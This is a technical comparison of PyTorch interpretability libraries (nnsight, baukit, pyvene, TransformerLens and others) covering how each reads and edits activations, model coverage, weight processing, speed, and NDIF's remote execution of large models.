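# nnsight compared with TransformerLens, baukit, pyvene and other interpretability libraries

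## How each library reads and changes a model's internal values

nnsight is a Python library for reading and changing the values that a neural network computes while it runs. A team at Northeastern University develops it, mainly for interpretability research, the study of how trained networks arrive at their outputs. Other libraries do much the same job. TransformerLens, which the researcher Neel Nanda began, is the main alternative. pyvene comes from Stanford, and baukit is a small toolkit by David Bau, who is also one of nnsight's creators. All four work with PyTorch, a framework in which researchers build and run neural networks.

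Descriptions of these libraries go out of date quickly. nnsight 0.8.4 (November 2026) no longer runs experiments the way its 2024 paper describes, and TransformerLens 3.0 (April 2026) changed how that library loads a model.

### Activations, modules and hooks

A network computes its output from its input through a long series of intermediate results called activations. PyTorch code organizes this computation into named modules, which can contain other modules. A language model contains a stack of layers, each with an attention block and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), and the MLP contains a few linear maps. Every module has a forward function that computes the module's output from its input.

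A hook is a function that a user attaches to a module and PyTorch calls whenever the module runs. A forward pre-hook receives the module's input before it runs, and a forward hook receives the input and output afterwards. Either can replace what it receives before the computation continues. This lets researchers intervene, which means deliberately changing an activation during a run to see the effect on the output. Reading an activation can show that some information is present in the model, but researchers have to intervene to find out whether the model uses it.

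*NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus et al., 2024), the paper that introduced nnsight, includes a small intervention that works well as a test case for all of these libraries. It is applied to Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight language model from Meta, on the prompt "The truth is the". In each layer, the MLP expands every token's vector into 14,336 numbers, called neurons, and a linear map named `down_proj` then compresses them. The intervention sets neurons 394, 5490 and 8929 to 10 at the last token, at the input of layer 16's `down_proj`. The model then continues with "lie" instead of "truth". A single prompt is weak evidence about what those neurons do in general, but the paper uses the example only to compare ways of writing an edit.

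With PyTorch alone, the edit looks like this:

```python
NEURONS = [394, 5490, 8929]

def force_on(module, args):
    args[0][:, -1, NEURONS] = 10

target = model.model.layers[16].mlp.down_proj
handle = target.register_forward_pre_hook(force_on)
logits = model(**tokens).logits
handle.remove()
```

Only one of these lines makes the change. The others define a callback, attach it to the model as a hook, and remove it. An experiment that reads or changes values at twenty places needs twenty attachments, and twenty callbacks if it does something different at each place. To keep a value, the researcher has to store it in a variable outside the callback. If the researcher forgets the last line, or an error stops the program before reaching it, the hook stays on the model and edits every later run without warning.

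### baukit

David Bau's *baukit* (2022) removes PyTorch hooks automatically and leaves most of the rest of PyTorch as it is. Its `Trace` class, used in a Python `with` block, attaches a hook to one named module and removes it when the block ends, even after an error. The user runs the model inside the block and then reads the module's output from an attribute of the `Trace` object. `TraceDict` does the same for a list of modules.

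*Utilities for instrumenting a pytorch model* (Bau, 2022) gives users few options. They can request a copy of a module's output, in case later code overwrites the original, or request the output's gradient. Setting `stop=True` ends the run after the chosen module by raising an exception that the `with` block catches, so the remaining layers don't run. To intervene, users supply a function, `edit_output`, that receives the module's output and returns a new one.

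baukit's `edit_output` cannot make the three-neuron edit at `down_proj`, because the edit has to change that module's input. The `retain_input` option only stores the input for the user to look at. Changing the stored input has no effect on the model, because baukit's hook runs after `down_proj` has computed its output.

There is a way round this for Llama. Its MLP obtains the neurons by multiplying two vectors element by element, the output of the activation function `act_fn` and the output of a linear map called `up_proj`. Both are modules, and baukit can edit both outputs. Setting the first to 10 and the second to 1 gives a product of 10:

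```python
def force_on(output, layer):
    output[:, -1, NEURONS] = 10 if layer.endswith("act_fn") else 1
    return output

mlp = "model.layers.16.mlp"
with TraceDict(model, [mlp + ".act_fn", mlp + ".up_proj"],
               edit_output=force_on):
    logits = model(**tokens).logits
```

Another route stays at `down_proj` and corrects its output. The map is linear, so if $x_i$ is the original value of neuron $i$ and $w_i$ is the matching column of the weight matrix, the edited output is

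$$y' = y + \sum_{i \in \{394,\,5490,\,8929\}} (10 - x_i)\, w_i .$$

baukit's hook stores the input before it calls the edit function, so the function can read $x_i$ from the stored input. Both workarounds are exact up to rounding, but they require the user to know how this particular MLP computes its output. A plain PyTorch pre-hook doesn't require this, so baukit is a less direct way to edit inputs than the PyTorch hooks it wraps.

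### pyvene

pyvene treats the intervention as an object in its own right. The researcher writes a configuration, a dictionary that gives the place in the model and the kind of change, and passes it to `IntervenableModel` together with the model. pyvene then attaches the hooks. The place can be the path of a module followed by `.input` or `.output`, so the three-neuron edit needs no detour:

```python
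def force_on(base, source):
    base[:, -1, NEURONS] = 10
    return base

pv_model = pyvene.IntervenableModel({
    "component": "model.layers[16].mlp.down_proj.input",
    "intervention": force_on,
}, model=model)
_, edited = pv_model(tokens)
```

The function takes two arguments because pyvene distinguishes two kinds of input. The base input is the prompt whose run the researcher wants to change, and a source input is a different prompt whose activations supply the new values. The three-neuron edit writes in a constant and ignores the source, but many experiments need one. In activation patching, a researcher replaces an activation in one run with the corresponding activation from another. A researcher might do this to find the layer where the replacement makes a model answer a prompt about the Colosseum as if it had named the Eiffel Tower. Activation patching is pyvene's basic operation.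 The user supplies both prompts and specifies which token positions correspond, and the library runs the source, collects the activation and puts it into the base run.

A configuration is data, so a researcher can save it, publish it and load it on another machine. This works best with pyvene's built-in intervention types. A custom function like the one above is arbitrary code, which anyone repeating the experiment also needs.

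Some of the built-in types have parameters that the user can train. Suppose a researcher suspects that a model stores some fact in a few directions of an activation, spread over many neurons. Let $b$ be the activation from the base run, $s$ the one from the source run, and $R$ a matrix whose $k$ rows are orthogonal unit vectors. The intervention replaces $b$ with

$$b' = b + R^{\top}(R s - R b),$$

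which swaps in the source's content along those $k$ directions and leaves everything else alone. Training adjusts $R$ while the model's own weights stay fixed, until the swap changes the model's answer in the way the hypothesis predicts. A user could build the same thing from hooks or in any of the other libraries. In pyvene the optimisable matrix and the bookkeeping for base and source come ready made.

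### TransformerLens

TransformerLens adds its own modules to the model, whereas the other libraries use existing ones. Each added module, called a `HookPoint`, returns its input unchanged. Because it is a module, PyTorch can attach a hook to it. TransformerLens places one after each intermediate step that a researcher is likely to care about and gives each a fixed name. For example, `blocks.5.attn.hook_pattern` is the hook point for layer 5's attention weights, which determine how much each token draws on earlier ones.

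Users mostly go through two methods. `run_with_cache` runs the model once and returns its output with a dictionary of activations under their names. `run_with_hooks` takes pairs of a name and a function, applies the functions during one run and then removes them. In HookedTransformer, the library's own transformer code, the product that enters Llama's `down_proj` has the name `hook_post`:

```python
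def force_on(value, hook):
    value[:, -1, NEURONS] = 10
    return value

logits = model.run_with_hooks(
    "The truth is the",
    fwd_hooks=[("blocks.16.mlp.hook_post", force_on)],
)
```

TransformerLens still uses a callback, but the user no longer has to remove it. Its advantage is that names like `hook_post` refer to the same quantity in GPT-2 as in other models, even though the original code names the surrounding modules differently. An analysis written for one model therefore often runs on another after changing one line.

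Someone has to add the HookPoints to the model, however. For HookedTransformer, that meant rewriting the transformer. Version 3.0 offers a different loader, TransformerBridge, that keeps the original code. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues argue that home-made hooks and systems with built-in access points both tie an experiment to one implementation of the network. They concede that for small models this is mostly a question of how to organise code, but with very large models it means that whoever designs the experiment must also deploy and store the model.

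### nnsight

In nnsight the callback disappears. The user opens a `with` block, the tracing context, and writes ordinary PyTorch statements about the model's modules, as though their values were already available. In the interface that NDIF's *nnsight* README gives for version 0.8.4 (NDIF, the National Deep Inference Fabric, is the Northeastern project behind the library), the example becomes:

```python
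model = TransformersModel("meta-llama/Llama-3.1-8B", dispatch=True)

with model.trace("The truth is the"):
    model.model.layers[16].mlp.down_proj.input[:, -1, NEURONS] = 10
    logits = model.output.logits.save()
```

In nnsight, every module has an `.input` and an `.output`, and code inside a `with` block can read or assign to either. nnsight discards values at the end of the block unless the user marks them with `.save()`. *NNsight and pytorch and large model remote inference*, an early post by the nnsight team on PyTorch's developer forum, explains that the library uses a `with` block for readability, because complicated edits stay in ordinary PyTorch code. Its example forces ten neurons across layers 12 to 16 of Llama 2 to be active. The batch contains two copies of three prompts, and the edit applies only to the second copy, so a single run gives both the normal and the altered answers.

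The forum post and the current README show almost the same code, but what happens when Python reaches the block has changed completely.

In the 2024 design that Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues describe, the model's values inside the block were proxies, or stand-ins for the real values. `down_proj.input`, for example, returned a proxy. nnsight overrode Python's basic operations to record anything the user did to a proxy in an intervention graph. Slicing the proxy added one entry to the graph, and assigning 10 added another. The model ran only after the block ended and the graph was complete.

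The paper defines a model's computation as a graph with two kinds of node, variables $V$ (values) and operations $A$ (in nnsight, modules). An intervention is another small graph, with variables $V'$ and operations $A'$, and two sets of edges connect it to the model. Getters, $\mathcal{G} \subseteq V \times A'$, carry values from the model to the user's operations. Setters, $\mathcal{S} \subseteq V' \times A$, carry results back into the model. The combined graph must have no cycles, so an edit cannot use a value from late in the network to change something that value depends on.

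nnsight could write this record out as JSON, store it or send it to another machine. But a proxy held no values, so the person writing the block could not use ordinary Python that depends on a number, such as an `if` that tests whether an activation exceeds a threshold. PyTorch's "fake tensors" let nnsight catch some mistakes before the run, but they carry only a shape and a data type, so they could not supply the missing values.

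**The present design.** Current versions keep the user's code as code. NDIF's *nnsight* README for version 0.6.2 outlines the mechanism, and NNsight's guide for AI coding agents fills in the detail. For the three-neuron edit it goes as follows:

1. Python reaches the `with` line. nnsight captures the source code of the block, parses it, and leaves the block without having run it.
2. nnsight compiles the captured code and starts it in a worker thread, a second strand of execution within the same program.
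3. The worker gets as far as `down_proj.input` and stops, since the model has not yet computed that value.
4. The model runs in the main thread. When it arrives at layer 16's `down_proj`, a PyTorch hook passes the actual input tensor to the worker. The main thread pauses while the worker writes 10 in three places.
5. The worker moves on to `model.output` and stops again. The model continues with the edited tensor to the end, another hook passes over the output, and the worker saves the logits and finishes.

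Only one thread runs at a time, so the two cannot interfere with each other. In its README for 0.8.4, NDIF explains this behaviour to users without mentioning threads, saying that a real tensor appears once the model reaches the module.

Because the tensors are real, the block can print them, check their shapes or branch on their contents. According to NNsight's guide, ordinary `if` statements can be used in a trace from version 0.5 onward, so the workarounds in older tutorials no longer apply. The block can also call the model's own modules. For instance, passing a middle layer's output through the final normalisation and the output head shows which next token the model would predict if it stopped there, a technique called the logit lens. One drawback of the new design is that code in the block must ask for modules in the order the model runs them, since the worker cannot go back to a value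 that has passed. Another is that finding and processing the block's source takes time. Version 0.5.13, from December 2025, added an optional cache for the source, which NDIF's *Releases* (2026) recommends for a trace inside a loop.

Activation patching takes more care in nnsight than in pyvene. Inside the trace, the user opens one `invoke` block for each prompt. Each block runs in its own worker thread and can access only its own rows of the batch. Suppose the Eiffel Tower block reads layer 5 and the Colosseum block overwrites its own layer 5 with that value. Both blocks need layer 5 at the same point in the forward pass, so the user adds a barrier that makes the second worker wait until the first has the value. Without the barrier, according to nnsight's guide, the program fails because the variable does not exist yet.

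nnsight shows the model's values in whatever form the model's code produces them, and that form can change. For a GPT-2 layer, the 0.6.2 README has `.output` as a tuple with the activations in position 0, and the 0.8.4 README has it as a plain tensor. An old line that edits `.output[0]` still runs on the plain tensor, but there it selects the first prompt in the batch. With one prompt the result is the same. With several, the edit silently misses all the others.

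### Values inside a module's forward function

Hooks can access only a module's inputs and outputs. The three-neuron edit is possible in pyvene, and through nnsight's `.input`, because the neurons are the input to the `down_proj` module. The multiplication that produces them takes place in the middle of the MLP's forward function. If the final projection were a bare matrix multiplication instead of a module, no hook could edit the neurons directly.

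Attention has this problem in practice. In the Hugging Face implementation of GPT-2, the model code that most of these tools start from, the attention module's forward function passes the queries, keys and values to another function, which calculates attention. The intermediate scores exist only inside that second function.

TransformerLens deals with this in advance by computing attention scores and weights as separate steps in its own code, with a HookPoint after each. The objection behind graphpatch, a smaller library by Evan Lloyd, is that someone has to edit the source of every architecture by hand, can introduce mistakes in doing so, and exposes only the values that seemed interesting at the time. *Introducing: interp-engine* (Lin, 2026) presents a newer library from the interpretability site Neuronpedia that also uses fixed points, with 34 standard ones for all architectures. It argues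 that shared names let researchers compare equivalent values across models.

nnsight's answer is `.source`, which opens up a forward function on demand. When the user asks for `attn.source`, nnsight rewrites that module's forward method so that every function or method call inside it has an `.input` and an `.output` of its own. Printing `attn.source` displays the code with a name beside each call, such as `attention_interface_0` for the central calculation in GPT-2, and the user can step into that function in the same way. Nobody has to prepare the model beforehand. On the other hand, the names come from the text of the code, so a new release of the Hugging Face library can change them, and the user has to read the code to know what a name refers to. Even NNsight's guide slips here. Its recipe for extracting attention weights takes the first element of what `attention_interface_0` returns,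 while the code it prints a few pages earlier shows that the first element is the attention output and the weights come second.

graphpatch avoids both the manual rewriting and the step of opening modules one at a time. It uses PyTorch's compiler tools to turn the model into a graph in which each intermediate value is a named node, and the user then records or replaces any node inside a `with` block. This reaches the product inside Llama's MLP whether or not a module consumes it. It depends, though, on the compiler being able to follow the forward function, which is not always the case for code that branches on its data.

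None of the three can read a value that the program never creates. Fast attention routines, for example, often do the whole calculation in a single operation and never store the attention weights. To get these weights from the Hugging Face code, a researcher has to load the model with its slower "eager" attention, which computes them explicitly.

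## Whether the library runs the original model code, and which models it can load

Until 2026, these libraries differed in whose code computed the activations. nnsight, baukit and pyvene attach to an existing model, usually the Hugging Face implementation, and run its code. TransformerLens ran its own transformer implementation. It took only the weights from the original model, and its HookedTransformer loader rearranged them to fit.

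Every model ran on this one transformer, so activation names carried over between models, but someone had to fit each new architecture into it by hand. In the release announcement *TransformerLens 3.0*, Larson (2026), the library's current primary maintainer, calls this manual work the biggest pain point of versions 1 and 2. Support for new models lagged behind the field, with roughly two dozen model families supported when version 2.0 was released, and any departure from the Hugging Face code could be a bug.

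HookedTransformer and the Hugging Face implementation usually produced different activations for the same prompt, and often different logits, the scores that the model turns into next-token probabilities. Some of the difference was intended, because HookedTransformer rewrote the weights on loading to make them easier to analyse, in ways that should not affect the predictions. The rest came from rounding errors or mistakes in the reimplementation.

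### Weight processing

HookedTransformer made three changes by default. The first removes the trainable parameters of LayerNorm, the operation that rescales the residual stream before each attention block and MLP reads it. (The residual stream is the running vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to.) For a row vector $x$, LayerNorm computes

$$\mathrm{LN}(x) = \hat{x}\,\mathrm{diag}(\gamma) + \beta, \qquad \hat{x} = \frac{x - \mathrm{mean}(x)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{var}(x) + \epsilon}},$$

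where $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are trained vectors. A linear map with weights $W$ and bias $b$ comes next, so

$$\mathrm{LN}(x)\,W + b = \hat{x}\,\mathrm{diag}(\gamma)W + \beta W + b.$$

The library can therefore store $W' = \mathrm{diag}(\gamma)W$ and $b' = b + \beta W$ and drop $\gamma$ and $\beta$ from the normalisation. After this step, called folding, you can read directly from the weight matrix how strongly the map responds to each direction of the normalised vector.

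The second change, centring, applies to weights that write to the residual stream, such as the output matrices of attention and the MLP. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of its input, so adding the same number to every entry of the residual stream doesn't affect anything that reads the stream through LayerNorm. The library can therefore subtract the mean from whatever each component writes. Centring is invalid for many newer models, including Llama, because they use RMSNorm, which divides by the root mean square without subtracting the mean. For example, centring turns the vector (3, 1) into (1, −1). Without the trained parameters, LayerNorm maps both vectors to (1, −1), but RMSNorm maps the first to about (1.34, 0.45) and the second to (1, −1).

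The third change centres the unembedding, the matrix that produces the logits, by subtracting its average over the vocabulary. For example, logits of (2, 1, 0) become (1, 0, −1). The softmax function, which turns logits into probabilities, depends only on the differences between logits, so both sets give probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Centring can change the probabilities if the model applies another nonlinear function to its logits before the softmax, as Gemma 2 does.

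These changes suit direct logit attribution, which splits a token's logit into contributions from individual heads and MLPs. Without centring, a component can appear important because it raises every logit equally, which has no effect on the prediction. But the changes also alter the activations, so a classifier or steering vector fitted to the processed activations may not work on the unprocessed ones, even though both versions of the model predict the same tokens.

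Whether folding works also depends on how an architecture arranges its normalisation. In July 2026 the maintainers tested Arcee's Trinity-Nano-Preview, a 6-billion-parameter model with additional normalisation after each attention block and MLP. Folding raised the model's loss from 2.34 to 10.87, according to the change log in the TransformerLens repository. An earlier test had passed on a tiny, randomly initialised model with the same architecture. The fault probably didn't appear there because new normalisation layers normally start with $\gamma = 1$, for which folding does nothing. The maintainers have since switched folding off for this architecture.

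### Rounding and mistakes in the reimplementation

Two programs can implement the same formula and still round differently. The difference is usually unimportant, but mixture-of-experts models can amplify it. Each layer of Mixtral has eight MLPs, called experts. A router scores them for every token, and only the top two run. If the second- and third-ranked experts score 1.300 and 1.299, an error of 0.002 can reverse their order. The model then runs a different expert, whose output may be very different.

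TransformerLens' documentation page *Special Cases* reports a test of Mixtral in half precision (16-bit numbers) in which the absolute error of the logits had a standard deviation of around 0.002. An error of that size changes the odds between two tokens by about 0.2%, which is harmless for most purposes. But a standard deviation can hide rare large errors, which rounding can produce by changing which experts process a token. The page recommends using higher precision or skipping the weight processing, since even an algebraically exact rewriting of the weights changes the rounding.

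Mistakes in a library's model code can make it run the right weights with the wrong token positions. TransformerLens' release notes for version 2.8.1 list a correction to the rotary base of the Llama 3.1 models, a constant used to encode those positions. According to the notes for version 2.9.0, a number of models had moved closer to their behaviour in the Hugging Face library. Anyone reproducing a result from that period should record the exact version of TransformerLens as well as the model.

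### TransformerBridge

TransformerBridge, the loader in TransformerLens 3.0, largely ended the old division between libraries that run the original model code and those that reimplement it. It wraps the Hugging Face implementation and uses an architecture adapter to map the original modules to standard components. For example, GPT-2's `transformer.h` and Llama's `model.layers` both become `blocks`, with the same hook points. Developers now write one adapter per architecture instead of a new forward pass.

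The bridge leaves the weights as they are unless the user asks for the old processing:

```python
bridge = TransformerBridge.boot_transformers("openai-community/gpt2")
bridge.enable_compatibility_mode()
```

According to the TransformerLens migration guide, the second line applies the three changes above and one more, which moves the bias of the attention values, $b_V$, into the bias of the attention output, $b_O$. The attention weights sum to 1, so $b_V$ adds the same amount whatever the weights are, and replacing $b_O$ with $b_O' = b_O + b_V W_O$ gives the same result. HookedTransformer works throughout version 3, but the developers have deprecated it and intend to remove it in the next major version.

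Writing an adapter still requires detailed knowledge of each model. CodeGen, for instance, stores its queries, keys and values in one matrix, split into four blocks, each in the order query, value, key. An adapter written for the usual order of query, key, value would swap the keys and values.

The bridge doesn't run only original code either, because some adapters recompute attention themselves to expose attention scores and weights. When the maintainers added Baidu's ERNIE 4.5, they found that this recomputation used Llama's method of encoding positions, which rotates pairs of numbers half a vector apart, whereas ERNIE rotates adjacent pairs. The bridge's logits were off by up to 13.6, enough in a single logit to change the odds between two tokens by a factor of about 800,000. They fixed this in the same round of work, along with an older bug that left dropout on in the recomputed attention.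 Dropout randomly discards values during training, and leaving it on meant the same prompt could give different results on each run. For Llama 4 and several other architectures, the adapter leaves attention entirely to the Hugging Face code.

Compatibility mode has crashed on GLM models and slightly altered StarCoder2's predictions. The standard tests missed both faults because the only tests that enable the mode need HookedTransformer for comparison, and the maintainers had run the tests without it. A user can check a model in a minute by running a few prompts before and after enabling the mode and comparing log-probabilities rather than raw logits, which centring is supposed to change.

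### Models listed and models verified

At launch, the bridge supported 48 architectures and 9,000 models, by Larson's count. The project's README now gives figures of more than 140 architecture families and more than 15,000 models. depscope's package index entry, *transformer-lens*, lists the library's version as 3.1.0. The README gives no release number for its larger counts, so an installed copy may support fewer.

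Most of these models are listed but not verified. A script scans the Hugging Face Hub, where developers publish models, and compares the architecture name in each model's configuration file with the names of the adapters. TransformerLens' *HuggingFace Model Scraper* specifies that the names must match exactly. The script does not run the model. After the scan of 7 July 2026, the registry listed 15,585 models. Once the maintainers had finished the accompanying tests, 1,109 of these models were verified, about one in fourteen.

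TransformerLens verifies a model by running it. Its `transformer_lens.tools.model_registry.verify_models` module describes four phases. The first compares the bridge with the Hugging Face model. The second and third can compare it with HookedTransformer, before and after weight processing. In the fourth, GPT-2 scores text the model generated. By default, the program selects the ten most downloaded untested models of each architecture. An untested fine-tune of a verified Llama model will probably work, since it uses the same code with different weights.

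Large models are a bigger worry because the maintainers ran the July tests on ordinary processors at full precision, which limited them to models of about 10 billion parameters. For architectures that exist only in larger sizes, such as Llama 4 and MiniMax-M2, they could verify only tiny stand-ins. A tiny stand-in had hidden the fault in Trinity's architecture. TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Models* lists each model's status and verification date in a searchable table, and warns that the text-quality scores cover only English.

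nnsight has no comparable number, because it needs no adapter. It can load whatever the Hugging Face library can load, on the day a model comes out. The 15,000 models are therefore no evidence that TransformerLens covers more than nnsight. They show how many models a researcher can open with TransformerLens' standard names.

### Different names and changing formats

Without standard module names, a researcher using nnsight, baukit or pyvene has to use the names in the original code, which vary between models and change over time. The list of layers is `model.transformer.h` in GPT-2 and `model.model.layers` in Llama, so switching models usually means changing the script.

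Changes of format are more dangerous because they may cause no error. Dumas (2025), in *nnterp*, describes one in version 4.54 of the Hugging Face Transformers library. Layers in Qwen and Llama models used to return a tuple whose first element was the activations, but from that version they returned the activations directly. Code that took element 0 then got the first prompt of the batch, a problem GPT-2 users also had between nnsight releases. Dumas writes that the change silently broke many interpretability experiments. Transformers' *release notes* (2026) for version 5, from January 2026, report 1,200 commits since the previous minor release, with further breaking changes and several refactors of the library's internals.

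nnterp, Dumas's own library, adds standard names to nnsight without replacing the model code. It uses nnsight's renaming feature, so that `layers`, `self_attn` and `mlp` work on every supported model while the original names remain available. It also provides accessors that return the activation tensor whether the module's output is a tuple or not:

```python
model = StandardizedTransformer("openai-community/gpt2")

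with model.trace("The truth is the"):
    early = model.layers_output[3]
    model.layers_output[10] = model.layers_output[10] + early
    logits = model.logits.save()
```

To run this on a Llama model, the user changes only the first line.

nnterp runs a short set of tests when it loads a model. They check that module outputs have the expected shapes, that attention probabilities sum to 1 if the user has enabled them, that an intervention changes the output, and that skipping layers preserves causality (no token should affect an earlier one). These tests caught the 4.54 change on its first day. Dumas describes them as sanity checks rather than guarantees, and they cannot establish that a name refers to the right quantity. For example, a tensor of attention probabilities with its heads in the wrong order would still have the right shape and sum to 1.

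The paper gives inconsistent figures for coverage, with 16 architecture families in the abstract and 21 in the validation section. The appendix is more useful than either figure because it lists the 26 model classes that worked in testing, so a user can look up a particular class. For models not on the list, the user supplies a table of names and runs the same tests.

nnterp standardises fewer places than TransformerLens does. Version 1.3.0 has no standard access to queries, keys or values, as Dumas notes in the package description, and the paper leaves activations inside the MLP to future work. The three-neuron edit from the previous section would still need Llama's own name, `down_proj`. Dumas's contrast between nnterp, which preserves the original code, and TransformerLens, which reimplements it, was correct in 2025 but does not apply to TransformerBridge.

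### Attention probabilities

Attention probabilities are available only from the slower eager code, mainly because of their size. An attention head computes

$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right), \qquad \text{output} = AV,$$

where $Q$, $K$ and $V$ hold the queries, keys and values and $d$ is the length of each query. The matrix $A$ contains the attention probabilities, one for every pair of tokens. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 heads per layer, so for a prompt of 8,192 tokens, one layer's matrices would take about 4.3 gigabytes in half precision. Fast routines such as FlashAttention avoid this by working through the matrix in small blocks, adding each block's contribution to the output and discarding it.

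To read or change $A$ in nnterp, the user passes `enable_attention_probs=True` when loading the model, and the library finds $A$ through nnsight's `.source`. Dumas warns that a new Hugging Face release may break this. At the time of the paper, four of the 26 model classes did not yet support access to $A$.

TransformerLens' bridge also uses eager attention so that it can expose these probabilities. Hugging Face models normally use a faster routine called `sdpa`. TransformerLens' adapter reference, *transformer_lens.model_bridge.supported_architectures package*, notes for Gemma 2 that the two are mathematically equivalent but give slightly different numerical results. A small mismatch with a model loaded the usual way therefore doesn't mean the adapter is faulty. A researcher can test the adapter itself by loading both copies with eager attention.

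### Beyond language models

nnsight and baukit can attach to the modules of any PyTorch model. So can pyvene, and Stanford NLP, the group behind it, lists recurrent networks, convolutional image models and Mamba, a sequence model without attention, among the types it supports. TransformerLens has moved in the same direction. The bridge has adapters for Mamba, for the audio model HuBERT and for vision-language models such as LLaVA, though the README still labels Mamba support experimental. An arbitrary network of the researcher's own design needs an adapter first.

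*TDHook* (Poupart, 2025) presents a library for models that don't fit the usual pattern of one input and one output, such as reinforcement-learning systems made of several networks. The library also works with any PyTorch model and includes more than 25 ready-made interpretability methods. It passes data in named collections of tensors, so a method can handle several inputs and outputs together. Poupart's comparison table marks nnsight and pyvene as compatible with any PyTorch model and TransformerLens as not, and it lists no ready-made methods for nnsight or pyvene. Poupart chose the table's features to highlight TDHook's strengths, and the table predates TransformerBridge.

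Penzai, a library from Google DeepMind, is for researchers who work in JAX, Google's framework for numerical computing, instead of PyTorch. It represents a model as a data structure whose parts the user can select, inspect and replace. For language models, Penzai converts published weights for use in its own transformer code, as HookedTransformer did, so its users also need to check the converted model against the original.

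## Speed, very large models and remote execution

Most experiments on a model that fits on one GPU run at about the same speed in all of these libraries. The choice of library matters more when a model is too large for the researcher's own machine or an experiment needs thousands of completions.

### Speed on one machine

In 2024, Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues timed nnsight, TransformerLens, pyvene and baukit on a machine with four Nvidia H100 GPUs. They measured how long each library took to load a model and then to run activation patching on one batch of 32 examples. The examples came from a test called indirect object identification. In "Anna and Tom went to the park, and Tom gave the ball to", for instance, the model should continue with "Anna". The results, in seconds, were:

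| Library | Load GPT2-XL | Load Gemma-7B | Load Llama-3.1-8B | Patch GPT2-XL | Patch Gemma-7B | Patch Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| baukit | 3.1 | 6.1 | 4.5 | 0.073 | 0.220 | 0.352 |
| pyvene | 3.1 | 6.3 | 5.7 | 0.074 | 0.222 | 0.348 |
| TransformerLens | 9.0 | 21.6 | 20.6 | 0.205 | 0.208 | 0.332 |
| nnsight | 3.5 | 6.4 | 6.0 | 0.073 | 0.227 | 0.335 |

TransformerLens took about 15 seconds longer than the others to load Llama, probably because it was converting the weights. This delay occurs once per session.

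Patching times were similar across the libraries on Gemma and Llama, where TransformerLens was slightly the fastest. On GPT2-XL, TransformerLens took nearly three times as long as the others, although the paper calls the times comparable for all three models. TransformerLens took about as long on GPT2-XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, as on Gemma-7B, which has 8.5 billion.

The paper doesn't explain this, but Python overhead is a plausible cause. PyTorch queues work on the GPU without waiting for it to finish, so slow Python code doesn't lengthen the run as long as the GPU stays busy. GPT2-XL has many layers (48) but little work in each, so the GPU may have been idle while Python code ran. TransformerLens spent about 4.3 milliseconds on each of these layers. At the same rate, Llama's 32 layers would need 0.14 seconds of Python time, well within the 0.33 seconds the whole run took.

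These figures are for older versions. The TransformerLens results are for HookedTransformer, and the nnsight results are for the design that recorded a graph before running the model. TransformerBridge should load faster, since it doesn't convert the weights by default. The current nnsight processes the source of each `with` block and passes control between threads. This overhead would matter most for short runs on small models.

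### How NDIF runs an experiment

The 405 billion parameters of Llama-3.1-405B take up 810 gigabytes in half precision, so just holding them in memory requires at least eleven 80-gigabyte GPUs. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues surveyed 184 interpretability papers and found that most studied much weaker models. Among the papers published since February 2023, 60.6% studied models that scored below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing scores 25%. More capable open models were available by then, and they suggest that the cost and engineering of running these models may have put researchers off.

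NDIF loads such models on its own GPUs and lets many researchers use the same copy. In the interface that NDIF documents for nnsight 0.8.4, the three-neuron edit needs an access key and one more argument to run remotely:

```python
model = TransformersModel("meta-llama/Llama-3.1-8B")
CONFIG.set_default_api_key(ndif_key)

with model.trace("The truth is the", remote=True):
    ...  # the same two lines as in the local version
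```

The local version of this code had `dispatch=True`, which loads the weights. Without it, nnsight builds only the model's structure, which is enough to write the experiment. The request then goes through these steps:

1. nnsight packages the contents of the `with` block and sends them to NDIF's web server. In 2024 the package was an intervention graph in JSON. Current versions send serialised Python code.
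2. A router passes the request to the GPUs that hold the model. If the model is spread over several GPUs, the process in charge of the first part forwards the experiment to the others.
3. The model runs, and the experiment reads and changes its activations on NDIF's hardware.
4. NDIF gathers the results, stores them and notifies the user's machine.
5. nnsight downloads the values that the user marked with `.save()` and assigns them to the local variables.

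Saving many activations can make downloads slow. Llama-3.1-405B has 126 layers and a residual stream of 16,384 numbers per token. For a prompt of 1,000 tokens, the residual stream after every layer is about 4.1 gigabytes in half precision, which takes more than a minute to download at 60 megabytes per second. If the experiment only needs the difference between two logits, the user can calculate it inside the block and download a single number.

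### Remote execution compared with local runs and Petals

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues tested NDIF on OPT, a family of Meta language models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. The time needed to load a model locally grew almost in proportion to its size, but NDIF users avoided this wait because the service had already loaded the models. Communication with the server added roughly the same delay to activation patching for every model size. The paper reports that remote execution was faster overall for models with about 3 billion parameters or more.

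The source of this advantage is unclear. A constant delay on top of the same computation would make remote patching slower for every model, so either the comparison includes loading time or the server ran the models faster than the local machine did. The threshold of 3 billion parameters is only a rough guide because it also depends on the network and on how busy the server is. Researchers who run many small experiments can reduce the delay by grouping traces in an nnsight `session`, which sends them as one request.

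The paper also compares NDIF with Petals, a system in which volunteers' computers each run some of a large model's layers. Petals lets researchers intervene on activations, but the intervention code runs on the researcher's own machine. To patch a layer, that machine has to download the activations, change them and send them back before the model can continue.

For this test, the team ran private copies of NDIF and Petals on a server with one GPU, over a network of about 60 megabytes per second. They were about equally fast at ordinary inference, but NDIF was much faster at activation patching because it made the changes and calculated the result on the server. This is good evidence that moving activations back and forth is slow. The test doesn't measure the speed of the public services, where Petals depends on volunteers' connections and NDIF's users share its GPUs.

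baukit and TransformerLens are tools for local experiments. pyvene can wrap a model loaded through nnsight, and pyvene's *NDIF Integration* describes plans to run such models remotely, though it labels remote calls as still under construction.

### Who can use NDIF

Users need a free key. NDIF's *Get Started* lists several sizes of Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-R1 among the hosted models and refers users to a status page for the full list. NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* also features OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B, the older GPT-J and the image generator FLUX.1-Schnell. The service can deploy models on demand, including checkpoints saved during training, but researchers should expect to wait for a model that isn't loaded. nnsight can also submit a job and collect the result later, so the user's program doesn't have to stay idle.

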